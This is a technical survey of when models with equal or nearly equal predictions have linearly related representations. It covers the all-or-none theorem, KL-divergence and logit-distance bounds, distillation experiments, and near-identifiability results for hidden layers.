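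**Linear subspaces.** A difference between two unembeddings may also encode the answer to a question about a text. For example, the log-odds of "Rome" against "Roma" right after the text might equal, apart from a constant, the log-odds of "English" against "Italian" after the text and a question about its language.

**Linear probing.** A probe is a linear classifier that takes a text's embedding as input. Here it must reproduce the probabilities that the model gives to each reply after the query. Under relational linearity, the logit of a reply y is g(y)·(R f(s) + r), so the probe's weights for y are Rᵀ g(y) and its constant term is r·g(y). This probe predicts the model's answer, which may be wrong, whereas researchers often train probes on the correct answers.

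**Linear steering.** Adding a steering vector v to f(s) changes the answer to one query but not the answers to a list of other queries. Let Γ_q be the set of directions in f(s) that affect the answer to query q, given by the image of Γ under Rᵀ. Then v must be orthogonal to Γ_q for every query on the list, but not for the query we want to change. Marconato and colleagues give a condition for such a vector to exist that involves the union of the subspaces for the other queries. The condition is correct only if "union" means their span. For example, if one of the other queries depends on the first coordinate, another depends on the second, and the chosen query depends on their sum, no suitable vector exists.

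This definition also differs from how steering is done in practice. In a transformer, later tokens use the hidden layers at earlier positions but never their final embeddings. Adding v to f(s) therefore changes the next-token prediction but not how the model processes a query added later. Researchers who want to influence later answers have to intervene in an earlier layer.

The experiments on longer completions provide some evidence against universal relational linearity. If relational linearity held exactly for every completion and every reply, all the logits in the extended table would be linear functions of f(s) and a constant, so the table's rank would be at most one more than the model's width. Weights that matched the embedding should then also work for later tokens, apart from the constant term. But when Golowich and colleagues chose the weights for their nonsense prompts by matching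 only the next-token logits, the total divergence rose from 4.95 to 14.41. This suggests that a text's last-layer embedding does not linearly determine the model's predictions several tokens later, although small errors in the fit may also have contributed to the rise.

### The all-or-none theorem

Suppose two models make equal predictions, and one of them represents a query linearly on Γ. Marconato and colleagues prove that the other also does so, on a corresponding subspace, if two conditions hold:

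- Γ lies within N, so the differences between replies are ones that affect predictions.
- Γ_q lies within M, so the answer depends only on parts of f(s) that affect the prediction of the next token.

The property then holds in all models that make these predictions or in none. The same is true of linear probing, as long as Γ contains the differences between the replies, and of the linear-subspace property for Γ_q.

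The proof is simplest for models that have equal widths and satisfy the diversity condition, since both conditions then hold automatically. Substituting f′ = A f into the equation for relational linearity gives

f′(s followed by q) = A R A⁻¹ f′(s) + A r,

which has the same form with a new matrix and vector. The other linear objects also have exact counterparts:

| Object | First model | Second model |
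|---|---|---|
| Relation | R and r | A R A⁻¹ and A r |
| Probe weights | w | A⁻ᵀ w |
| Steering vector | v | A v |
| Difference between unembeddings | γ | A⁻ᵀ γ |

Here A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Two models can therefore share a linear property even if their matrices and directions look different.

The condition on Γ_q matters when a text contains information that is useful only later. Suppose a model stores t(s), the number of plus signs in the text so far, in a coordinate that has no effect on the next token. Suppose also that if someone then asks whether there are many plus signs, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are t(s) minus 5. The model represents this query linearly. A second model could store the cube of t(s) in that coordinate and make the same predictions, but its answer would not be a linear function of the embedding.

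Researchers have tested whether directions transfer between models of different widths, but in hidden layers, where the theorem does not apply. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses different rules for probes and steering vectors, as in the table above. It fits a separate linear map from each model to the other, because a map between spaces of different dimensions has no inverse. It transfers probes with the transpose of the map from the target model back to the source.

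*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) instead fits one linear map between the unembeddings of two models and applies it to steering vectors. Vectors transferred from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version mostly had effects similar to those of the originals. According to the table, unembeddings and steering vectors need different maps unless A is a rotation or reflection, possibly with an overall rescaling. The transfer may have worked because the map is close to one of these, or because steering works even when the direction is only roughly right.

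### Parallelism and the principal component plots

When two models make the same predictions, vectors that are parallel in one are guaranteed to be parallel in the other only within N. Consider a model whose embeddings have the form (f₁, f₂, 0), but whose shifted unembeddings span all three dimensions. N is then the plane of the first two coordinates. Suppose the "easy" difference is (1, 2, 0) and the "lucky" difference is (2, 4, 0), so they are parallel. A second model could have (1, 2, 5) and (2, 4, −3) instead and make the same predictions, because the third coordinate of every embedding is zero. These two vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about −0.17.

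Marconato and colleagues consider the hypothesis that researchers should find a property in many models only if all equivalent models share it. Parallelism in the full space seems to be a counterexample. Several studies have found it by plotting principal components. Large arbitrary parts of the vectors outside M and N would dominate the variance and hide the parallel lines, so these parts must be small in trained models, even though equal predictions do not require this.

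They offer two possible explanations. The first is that people happen to choose widths for which the diversity condition holds. M and N are then the whole space, and equivalent models of the same width share parallelism everywhere. This is plausible for language models, but it doesn't fully resolve the puzzle. The models may only barely satisfy the condition, which would leave directions with tiny effects on predictions almost unconstrained.

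The other explanation is that the architecture or training algorithm favours some equivalent models over others. Marconato and colleagues do not propose a specific mechanism, but the gradient of the training loss suggests one. For a text x, the gradient with respect to g(y) is a multiple of f(x), so a step of plain gradient descent changes the unembeddings only along directions in the span of the current embeddings. Weight decay shrinks any initial components orthogonal to that span. The argument holds only roughly for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, because Adam rescales each coordinate separately.

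The plots are also weaker evidence about next-token predictors than they seem, because neither of the two examples that Marconato and colleagues cite shows the last-layer representations that the theorem covers. One shows word2vec vectors, and the other shows activations from a hidden layer of a Llama model. A better test would measure how much of the variance in a language model's unembeddings lies in directions that barely affect its predictions.

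### Why a property is shared and why it arises

The all-or-none theorem explains why a linear property of one model would appear in every other model with the same predictions, but not why any model has the property. If a model's predictions do not allow a query to have a linear representation, the theorem implies that all models with those predictions lack one. Marconato and colleagues make this distinction and leave the origin of linear properties to future work. Other researchers have tried to explain that origin with assumptions about latent concepts behind text.

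Whether trained models have these properties is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence for relational linearity is mixed so far. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trains linear maps from a subject's hidden vector to the unembedding of the correct answer, using 80% of the subjects, and tests them on the rest. It scores each map by its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. These scores are far above chance, whereas Hernandez and colleagues, who had less data for each relation, had earlier found no such linear encoding of the unembeddings. But the theorem assumes an equation that holds exactly for every possible text, and the trained maps fall well short of that.

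The matrices may also be less specific than the name "relation" suggests. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) took linear maps fitted to one relation and applied them to the subjects of other relations. They found that the maps extract broad properties shared by several relations. For example, the maps from a capital city to its country and from a dish to its country of origin both extract a general "country of" property.

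## Models whose predictions are close but not equal

Since separately trained networks never make identical predictions, the exact theorem matters in practice only if nearly equal predictions lead to nearly linear relations between embeddings. Whether they do depends on how we measure the difference between predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that a small KL divergence, the quantity that cross-entropy training reduces, does not guarantee a nearly linear relation. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (the same four researchers and Simon Buchholz, 2026) proved that a small difference between logits does.

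### Two models with swapped clusters

For one input x, the KL divergence between two models is

Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)],

where the sum runs over the labels. Averaging over inputs gives the divergence between the models. Each log-ratio counts in proportion to the first model's probability for that label, so two models can disagree wildly about labels that are very unlikely in both and still have a tiny divergence.

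In this example, two models have the same four labels, a, b, c and d, and a two-dimensional representation space. In the first model, the unembeddings of a, b, c and d point right, up, left and down, respectively, and all have length ρ. The embedding of each input has length 1 and points in the same direction as the unembedding of its correct label. The second model is the same except that the embeddings and unembeddings for c point down and those for d point left.

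For an input whose correct label is c, the logits of a, b, c and d are −ρ, 0, ρ and 0 in the first model, and 0, −ρ, ρ and 0 in the second. Both models give c the same probability, and they differ only in whether a or b is less likely. As ρ grows, the probabilities of the wrong labels shrink towards zero, and so does the KL divergence between the models, which is 0.13 when ρ is 3, 0.00045 when ρ is 10, and 0.00000004 when ρ is 20.

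The embeddings do not depend on ρ, and no matrix maps one model's embeddings to the other's. Inputs labelled a have the embedding (1, 0) in both models, so the matrix would have to keep (1, 0) in place, and therefore (−1, 0) too. But inputs labelled c move from (−1, 0) to (0, −1). If the four labels are equally common, the two models' embeddings are perfectly correlated along one diagonal of the plane and uncorrelated along the other, so mean CCA is 0.5 for every ρ.

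This doesn't contradict the exact theorem, because the two models' predictions are never exactly equal. For the input labelled c, the log-odds of a against b are −ρ in one model and ρ in the other. The theorem reconstructs embeddings from log-odds like these, and the two models' log-odds move further apart as the KL divergence falls.

Nielsen and colleagues prove the general result for any representation space with at least two dimensions and more labels than dimensions. Permuting more labels lowers the similarity further. In their simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

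Their proof has a small gap. It shows that the divergence goes to zero for each input separately, which doesn't guarantee that the average does too. The average does go to zero if the dataset is finite, or if every embedding keeps some minimum distance from the borders between clusters. But their construction includes an infinite sequence of inputs that approach a border, and if those inputs are common enough, the average divergence grows with ρ instead. The theorem still holds, because one can leave gaps between the clusters, as in the example above.

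### Equal loss and different clusters

If every input in a dataset has exactly one correct label, the same construction gives two models whose cross-entropy losses are both as close to zero as we like but whose embeddings are far from linearly related. In the four-label example with ρ = 10, both losses are about 0.00009.

Text doesn't satisfy the corollary's assumption, because most passages have several reasonable continuations, and a good language model has to match their relative probabilities. This fixes some of the log-odds but leaves the rest nearly unconstrained, since after most passages only a few tokens are plausible and tens of thousands are not. Nielsen and colleagues make this point themselves.

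To see whether training produces such permutations, they trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using two-dimensional embeddings so that they could plot them. Images of the same class formed clusters. Some clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run, but others changed neighbours between runs. In one model the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. These two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean CCA of only 0.55.

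This is good evidence that equal performance does not imply linear similarity. It is weaker evidence about models with nearly equal predictions, because these two models' predictions were quite different. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which means that the second model typically gave a label drawn from the first model's predictions about a third of the probability that the first model gave it. The representations also had only two dimensions, so the ten clusters had to form something like a ring, where each has only two neighbours. In a network with hundreds of dimensions, a cluster can be near several related ones at once, so permutations may be less common.

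### Rescaling the log-odds

Nielsen and colleagues then looked for a distance between predictions that does control similarity. Their log-likelihood variance distance starts from the log-odds of each label against a reference label, and in particular from the standard deviation of these log-odds across inputs. They divide each model's log-probabilities by this standard deviation, subtract one model's result from the other's, and measure how much the difference varies across inputs. The largest value over all labels is the first part of the distance. The second part does the same with inputs and labels exchanged. (Two further terms, with a weight of only 0.00001 in the experiments, make the result a true metric.)

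Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor ρ, so the distance in the simulation stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

The accompanying theorem bounds the dissimilarity between the two models' vectors of log-odds, which are Lᵀf(x) and L′ᵀf′(x) in the notation of the exact theorem. To compute this dissimilarity, one standardises every coordinate, finds pairs of directions with the greatest covariance between the models, and subtracts the average covariance from 1. If the distance between the predictions is at most ε, the dissimilarity is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions.

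The dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2d). This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The two CIFAR-10 models had an ε of 1.55. The theorem also requires a stronger diversity condition, which must hold for every choice of labels from a set that leaves out only one label. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and that measured dissimilarity grows more slowly than it allows.

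Their last experiment tested whether wider networks end up closer to one another. They drew points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, labelled them by angle with 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, and trained 20 networks at each of five widths between 16 and 256 units. As width increased, the log-likelihood variance distance fell on average and varied less, and the representations became more similar. They discarded networks with accuracy below 90%. With six classes, this removed four of the narrowest networks and none of the widest, which should have weakened the apparent trend, if anything.

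Unlike the width comparison by Roeder and colleagues, this experiment shows predictions and representations changing together. It does not show that closer predictions made the representations more similar, because most of the distances were too large for the bound to apply.

### Logit distance

The 2026 paper replaces this complicated distance with a simple one. Each model's unembeddings are first shifted to sum to zero, which does not affect predictions. For each input, the squared differences between the two models' logits are then summed over all k labels. The logit distance D is the square root of the average of this sum over inputs. Every label counts equally, however unlikely. In the example with swapped clusters, D is 1.41ρ, so at ρ = 10 it is 14, while the KL divergence is 0.00045.

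*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* proves that

mean CCA ≥ 1 − D² / (dμ).

Here μ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's logits. It measures how much the logits vary in the direction where they vary least. A model that barely satisfies the diversity condition has a very small μ, so this theorem accounts for near-failures of the condition, which the exact theorem does not.

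The three-token models from earlier show how much this matters. Suppose the two coordinates of the embedding are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. With the unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), μ is 1/3, and a logit distance of 0.26 is small enough to guarantee a mean CCA of 0.9. With the unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0.01), which lie almost on a line, μ is about 0.000017, and the same guarantee requires a logit distance below 0.002.

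Mean CCA is an incomplete measure of linear equivalence because it compares embeddings and unembeddings separately, and doesn't measure whether the linear maps relating them are consistent. Doubling all of a model's unembeddings changes its predictions, but both scores between the original and the changed model are still 1. The paper therefore defines a second measure, linear identifiability dissimilarity. When the two models' predictions differ, the exact theorem's formula for A can give a different matrix for each choice of d labels. The measure uses each of these matrices to map the second model's embeddings onto the first's, and averages the squared errors. It is zero exactly when the predictions are equal.

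The logit distance also bounds the dissimilarity, which is at most √(2d/(k − 1)) · D/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of any matrix of d shifted unembeddings. This bound is likely to be weak for language models. If two tokens in a large vocabulary have almost the same unembedding, σ must be small, because it can be no larger than the length of the difference between them.

A third bound, on probes, is the most relevant to interpretability. Suppose a linear probe on the first model's embeddings gives the probabilities of some concept, such as whether a sentence is true. Then some linear probe on the second model's embeddings comes within ½‖B‖²D² of it in KL divergence. The matrix B expresses the first probe's weights as linear combinations of the unembeddings, and ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B can stretch a vector. ‖B‖ has to be large if the concept lies in a direction that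 hardly affects the logits, so the guarantee is weakest for the concepts that least affect the model's predictions.

### When KL divergence bounds the logit distance

The KL divergence is never more than D²/2, so close logits imply a small divergence. The reverse is false without further assumptions. Suppose there are two outcomes, and two models give the first one probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰. Its log-probabilities differ by 11.5, but the KL divergence is only about 10⁻⁴.

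The paper rules out such cases by assuming that both models give every label a probability of at least τ, for some τ below 1/3. Then

D² ≤ [4(log τ)² / τ] · KL.

To prove this, let r be the ratio p/p′ for a label. The KL divergence equals the sum of p′(r log r − r + 1) over labels, because the added terms p′(1 − r) sum to zero. No term in the sum is negative, and calculus shows that (log r)² is at most 4(log τ)² times r log r − r + 1. Since p′ is at least τ, (log r)² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the label's term in the sum.

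The factor in front of the KL divergence is very large for realistic values of τ. At τ = 0.00001, log τ is −11.5, its square is 132.5, and the factor is about 53 million. To guarantee a logit distance of at most 1, the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.00000002. A divergence of 0.01, which would be very small for two separately trained language models, would allow D² to be as large as 530,000. If that were spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every logit would differ by about 3.3, enough to change each token's odds by a factor of 26.

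Even this makes the bound look better than it is. With 50,000 tokens, a floor of 0.00001 on each token's probability would use up half of the total. A useful language model gives most tokens far less than that, and the factor grows quickly as τ falls. At τ = 0.0000000001, it is about 21 trillion.

The paper shows by example that the factor 1/τ is unavoidable, so a better proof would not help much. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.00002, the other gives it 0.00001, and both put all the remaining probability on a single alternative, the squared difference in the token's log-probability is already more than 100,000 times the KL divergence. The same example shows that replacing KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, its symmetric relative, does not remove the factor.

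### Distillation experiments

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, usually by minimising KL divergence. If the theory holds in practice, students trained this way could closely match the teacher's predictions but lose the linear structure of its embeddings, while students trained on the teacher's logits should keep it.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* tests this on three datasets. The first is synthetic, with seven classes and two-dimensional embeddings. The second is CIFAR-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes, with 50-dimensional embeddings. The third is SUB, a set of generated images of birds from 33 classes, with ten-dimensional embeddings. Each SUB image also has a label for one attribute, such as the colour of the crest, and this label has 33 possible values. The teachers were trained so that both the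 class and the attribute could be read linearly from the embedding. The students minimised KL divergence, the squared logit distance, or the sum of absolute differences between logits. The last of these can make training more stable. The results are averages over five teachers with five students each.

| Dataset | Model | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher | Dissimilarity |
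|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Teacher | 0.999 | – | – | – |
| | KL student | 0.999 | – | 0.58 | 49.5 |
| | Absolute logit student | 0.999 | – | 0.999 | 1.44 |
| | Squared logit student | 0.999 | – | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | Teacher | 0.54 | – | – | – |
| | KL student | 0.48 | – | 0.52 | 87.6 |
| | Absolute logit student | 0.49 | – | 0.77 | 4.56 |
| | Squared logit student | 0.49 | – | 0.76 | 0.66 |
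| SUB | Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – | – |
| | KL student | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 3,100 |
| | Absolute logit student | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 10.0 |
| | Squared logit student | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.6 |

(The dissimilarities depend on the scale of the teacher's embeddings, so they are comparable only within a dataset.)

On SUB, the KL students named the bird slightly more accurately than their teachers did, but a linear probe on their embeddings identified the attribute with an accuracy of only 0.06, compared with 0.03 for guessing. This is probably because the attribute mainly affects the logits of improbable classes, which barely change the KL divergence. As the students' embeddings widened from two to ten dimensions, their label accuracy soon matched the teacher's, but their concept accuracy and mean CCA stayed low.

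On the synthetic data, a plot shows the cause. In the teacher's embedding space, class 1 is next to classes 2 and 6. The student trained on absolute logit differences has the same arrangement, but the KL student has a different one, much as in the construction with swapped clusters.

The logit students also had lower concept accuracy than the teacher on SUB, by 17 to 20 points, despite a mean CCA of 0.99. A mean over ten correlations can be high even if the student reproduces one direction less well, and the bound on probes allows large losses for concepts in such directions. On CIFAR-100, where teachers and students were networks of different sizes, even the logit students reached a mean CCA of only about 0.77.

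On the synthetic data and SUB, the logit students ended up closer to the teacher than the KL students did, even in KL divergence. The KL students had therefore not fully minimised their own objective, and worse optimisation may explain some of the difference in similarity. The experiments show that KL distillation as ordinarily run can destroy linear structure, but they do not compare students at equal KL divergence. The constructed examples remain the better evidence for that case.

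The paper acknowledges that a student trained to minimise logit distance has to copy any noise in the teacher's logits along with the structure. Some of those logits may be noise because the teacher learns little about how improbable the improbable labels are. The value of training on logits therefore depends on whether the teacher's embeddings contain something worth preserving, such as known concepts.

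### Evidence from language models

None of these experiments used a language model, and the paper leaves that to future work. A direct test would distil one language model twice into students of the same width, once with KL divergence and once with logit distance, and compare mean CCA and probe accuracy at the last layer. No one seems to have published such a test yet, but several studies from 2026 are relevant.

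Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, come closest to addressing whether models with similar predictions have linearly equivalent representations. They prove that, under a smoothness assumption, two language models with similar next-token predictions also respond similarly to small changes in their input embeddings. They also measured how much each token of a text influences a model's outputs. Among models with the same tokenizer, pairs with closer logits agreed more about which tokens were influential. This is consistent with the idea that models with close logits behave similarly internally. However, it does not test linear equivalence, because a token's influence depends on the whole function from input to output, not on the coordinates the last layer uses.

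*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared ten models by whether they rank pairs of texts in the same order from most to least similar. The rank correlation was 0.88 for similarity between next-token distributions and 0.61 for similarity between last-layer vectors. An invertible matrix can change which of two pairs is closer together, so the lower figure is not evidence against linear equivalence.

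A similar problem affects the one comparison of a distilled language model with its original. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers, using a similarity score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Rotations and uniform rescaling don't change this score, but other linear maps can. Between layers at the same relative depth, the score falls from almost 1 in the early layers to 0.79 in the late ones. That drop could come from a harmless linear map, a real loss of linear structure, or both, and CKA cannot distinguish between them.

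The GPT-2 comparison by Roeder and colleagues and other experiments have nevertheless found linear similarity between networks trained with cross-entropy, which in effect minimises KL divergence. The bounds do not explain this similarity. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* suggests that something else must favour similar solutions, perhaps what happens early in training. The counterexamples prove that dissimilar solutions exist, but they do not show how often gradient descent finds them.

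Developers of language models still distil with KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) calls its method "logits distillation", but the method minimises the KL divergence between the output distributions. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) computes the divergence over only the teacher's 8,192 most likely tokens, which saves memory but discards the log-odds of all the others. To preserve the teacher's internal geometry, it also adds a penalty that raises the CKA between the hidden layers of teacher and student. The bounds on logit distance do not apply to those layers, but Nelson and colleagues have a different near-identifiability theorem that does.

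## Hidden layers before the last one

The softmax theorems cover only a network's last layer, but interpretability researchers mostly work with earlier ones. In the middle layers of language models, they train probes, add steering vectors, and fit sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a hidden vector as a sum of a few learned directions. The fact that two models make the same predictions guarantees almost nothing, on its own, about linear structure in these layers.

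### Undoing a change in the next layer

A middle layer that computes the vector (h₁, h₂) could instead output (h₁, h₂ + h₁²) without changing the model's predictions for any input, provided the next layer begins by subtracting the square of the first coordinate from the second. All later computation then uses the original vector. The same holds for any other invertible map if the next layer begins by applying its inverse.

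The change can hide a concept from a linear probe. Say h₂ is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, while h₁ tracks something unrelated, such as sentence length. In the original network, a linear probe can read truth from h₂. In the changed network, false sentences with h₁ equal to −3, 3 and 0 have the vectors (−3, 8), (3, 8) and (0, −1). A true sentence with h₁ = 0 has the vector (0, 1), which lies inside the triangle formed by those three points, so no straight line can separate the true sentences from the false ones.

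Under the diversity condition, the model cannot undo a nonlinear transformation of the last layer's representation, such as squaring, because the only remaining step is an inner product with fixed unembeddings, which can undo only a linear transformation.

A real network has a fixed architecture that may be unable to subtract a square exactly, but standard components can undo some other nonlinear changes. Two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can compute the absolute value of h₁, so one block can add |h₁| to h₂ and another can subtract it. This is harder in a transformer, because it normalises the vector before each block and has an attention step in between. These obstacles may rule out some changes, but the softmax proof does not use them.

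*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the general rule for a network split into a representation and a head, which turns the representation into a prediction. The predictions determine a property of the representation exactly when that property is the same for every permitted pair of representation and head that makes those predictions. Appending information that the head does not use is a simple way to change a property without changing the predictions, as with the unused coordinates in the earlier examples.

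The criterion follows almost immediately from the definition of identifiability. It is useful mainly because it draws attention to which pairs of representation and head are permitted. Sevetlidis shows that restricting these pairs can make a property identifiable again. For instance, if the head must give different outputs for different representations, then a change to the input leaves the representation unchanged exactly when it leaves the predictions unchanged. The softmax theorem also relies on a restriction, since it requires a linear head and a diversity condition that rules out coordinates that don't affect the predictions.

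### Why injectivity is not enough

A recent theorem about transformers is relevant to this gap but may not fill it. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer language model almost surely gives different prompts different vectors at the last token. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient steps.

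For any two prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They then show that gradient descent cannot move random weights into that probability-zero set. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last.

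This result concerns whether the vector retains the information in the prompt, not how it encodes that information. A lookup table that assigned a random vector to every prompt would also be injective, but a linear probe trained on some of its vectors would be useless on the rest. Adding h₁² to h₂ also preserves injectivity. Injectivity gives only the top row of the earlier table of leftovers, where any invertible map may relate two models.

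The guarantee also covers only vectors that come from actual prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that components such as normalisation layers are not injective on arbitrary vectors, so language models are invertible only in an input-restricted sense. This restricted invertibility is not enough for a theorem that treats the later layers as a smooth invertible map.

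### Later layers that nearly preserve distances

Nelson and colleagues prove such a theorem. They rule out most insert-and-undo changes by limiting how much the later layers can distort distances.

The definition of identifiability is first relaxed to allow an error of up to ε. A hidden layer is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to a class of maps if, for any two models that minimise the loss, some map in the class brings one model's vectors within ε of the other's for essentially every input. The structural definition is relaxed in the same way.

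Let h(x) be the hidden vector and q the function that the later layers compute from it. This function is locally (1 + L)-bi-Lipschitz if it stretches or shrinks the distance between nearby vectors by a factor of at most 1 + L. The theorem assumes that two models have equal outputs, that their later layers are smooth, injective and (1 + L)-bi-Lipschitz, and that their hidden vectors fill convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Then some combination of a rotation, a reflection and a shift brings one model's hidden vectors within

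ε = c_D · √(2L + L²) · Δ

of the other's. Δ is the largest distance between two hidden vectors, and c_D is a constant that depends only on the number of dimensions D.

The proof starts from the equal outputs, q(h(x)) = q′(h′(x)). Applying q and then the inverse of q′ therefore maps h(x) to h′(x). Each step changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so together they change them by a factor of at most (1 + L)². Convexity extends this bound to distant points, because small distances add up along a straight line. A 2001 theorem by Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä then shows that a map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid one.

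The condition excludes the inserted square when L is small. Near h₁ = 1, the map from (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, h₂ + h₁²) stretches some small distances by a factor of 2.4 and shrinks others by the same factor. If the original later layers barely distort distances, the changed ones must distort some distances by a factor of about 2.4 to undo the square.

### How demanding the condition is

If L is zero and the hidden layer is as wide as the last one, the later layers can only rotate, reflect and shift the vectors, with no nonlinear computation. The theorem is therefore strongest when the hidden layer differs from the last layer by little more than a change of coordinates. A transformer's later layers presumably do more than that.

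Distortions can also multiply with depth. If each of 16 later layers changes distances by up to 5%, together they can change them by a factor of 2.2. Distorting distances can also help a language model predict the next token. Two differently worded prompts with the same likely continuation should end up close together, while two prompts that differ only by a "not" may have to end up far apart.

The constant c_D makes the bound much weaker still. In three dimensions it is about 18.8, so L must be below 0.0014 for ε to be smaller than Δ. Under Nelson and colleagues' recursive formula, c_D grows at least exponentially with dimension, and for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 it exceeds 10²⁶⁸. A sharper approximation theorem might improve the bound, but at present it is uninformative for a real language model.

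Language models also violate other assumptions. A finite vocabulary and context length allow only finitely many prompts, so their hidden vectors are isolated points and cannot fill a convex region. Without convexity, a model could rotate separate clusters differently and still preserve the small distances within each. Attention also makes a prediction depend on the hidden vectors at earlier positions, so q is not a function of a single token's vector.

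The application to language models has a further gap. Nelson and colleagues take the last-layer embeddings as the outputs. The proof requires these to be equal in both models, but equal predictions determine them only up to a matrix A. The three-token models from earlier are a counterexample. If their embeddings are treated as the hidden layer and the later layers do nothing, L is zero and the theorem would imply a rigid map between the two models. But the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) changes lengths and angles. Using centred logits as the outputs could repair the argument, but then the output matrix would also have to nearly preserve distances.

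Nelson and colleagues defend the condition by citing evidence that weight decay, residual connections and other common techniques push networks towards preserving small distances. They acknowledge that the condition is hard to test and call this their main limitation.

### Tests of the theorem

Their most direct test used pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The hidden layer had two dimensions. The three-layer decoders used orthogonal matrices and an activation function that multiplied negative numbers by a constant α. This limits the decoder's distortion to 1/α³, which is 8 for α = 0.5 and 1.4 for α = 0.9. As α approached 1, the error left after the best rigid map fell towards zero. The theorem predicts this, although at α = 1 the decoder is linear.

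Nelson and colleagues also compared pretrained models that shared an architecture and training data. The table gives the average error for each kind of map they fitted, as a fraction of the largest distance between two vectors. ICA, the method for separating mixed signals, is meant to find matching coordinates without using the other model.

| Pair | Reordering coordinates | ICA, then reordering | Rigid map | Linear map |
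|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, one pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, another pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

The Pythia and ResNet-18 vectors come from the layer that feeds the output, so this experiment did not test a middle layer of a language model. Nelson and colleagues call the linear agreement of the Pythia models excellent, but an error of 0.131 is hard to judge because typical distances may be much smaller than the largest one. In the masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden parts of images, the tested layer does feed a nonlinear decoder. A linear map left less than half the error that a rigid map left in these models, so their decoders probably do not come close to preserving distances.

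A second theorem in the paper shows that if ICA converges well, it can make representations that are nearly identifiable up to a linear map nearly identifiable up to the order and sign of their coordinates. In the table, ICA closed 25% to 59% of the gap between reordering and the best rigid map. On four image datasets with known factors such as shape and position, applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average score for whether each coordinate tracks a single factor from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised model. The paper also proves that this procedure approximately recovers the true factors under further assumptions, including independent non-Gaussian factors and perfect reconstruction.

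### Measured linear maps between middle layers

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear maps between the middle layers of separately trained language models of different sizes from the same family. For each pair of models, they trained one map in each direction, each with an offset. To build each hybrid, they ran the early layers of one model, applied the map, and continued with the later layers of the other. The table gives the next-token loss of each original model and each hybrid.

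| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The hybrids' losses are below the 10.8 that guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give, so the later layers can clearly use the other model's vectors. But every hybrid performs worse than both of the models it combines. GPT-2 small followed by GPT-2 medium performs almost as well as GPT-2 small, whereas the corresponding Gemma hybrid typically assigns the correct token about half the probability that Gemma 2 2B does.

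Chen and colleagues found that features responding to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those responding to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Steering vectors that change the language of a response worked after transfer for some languages and hardly at all for others.

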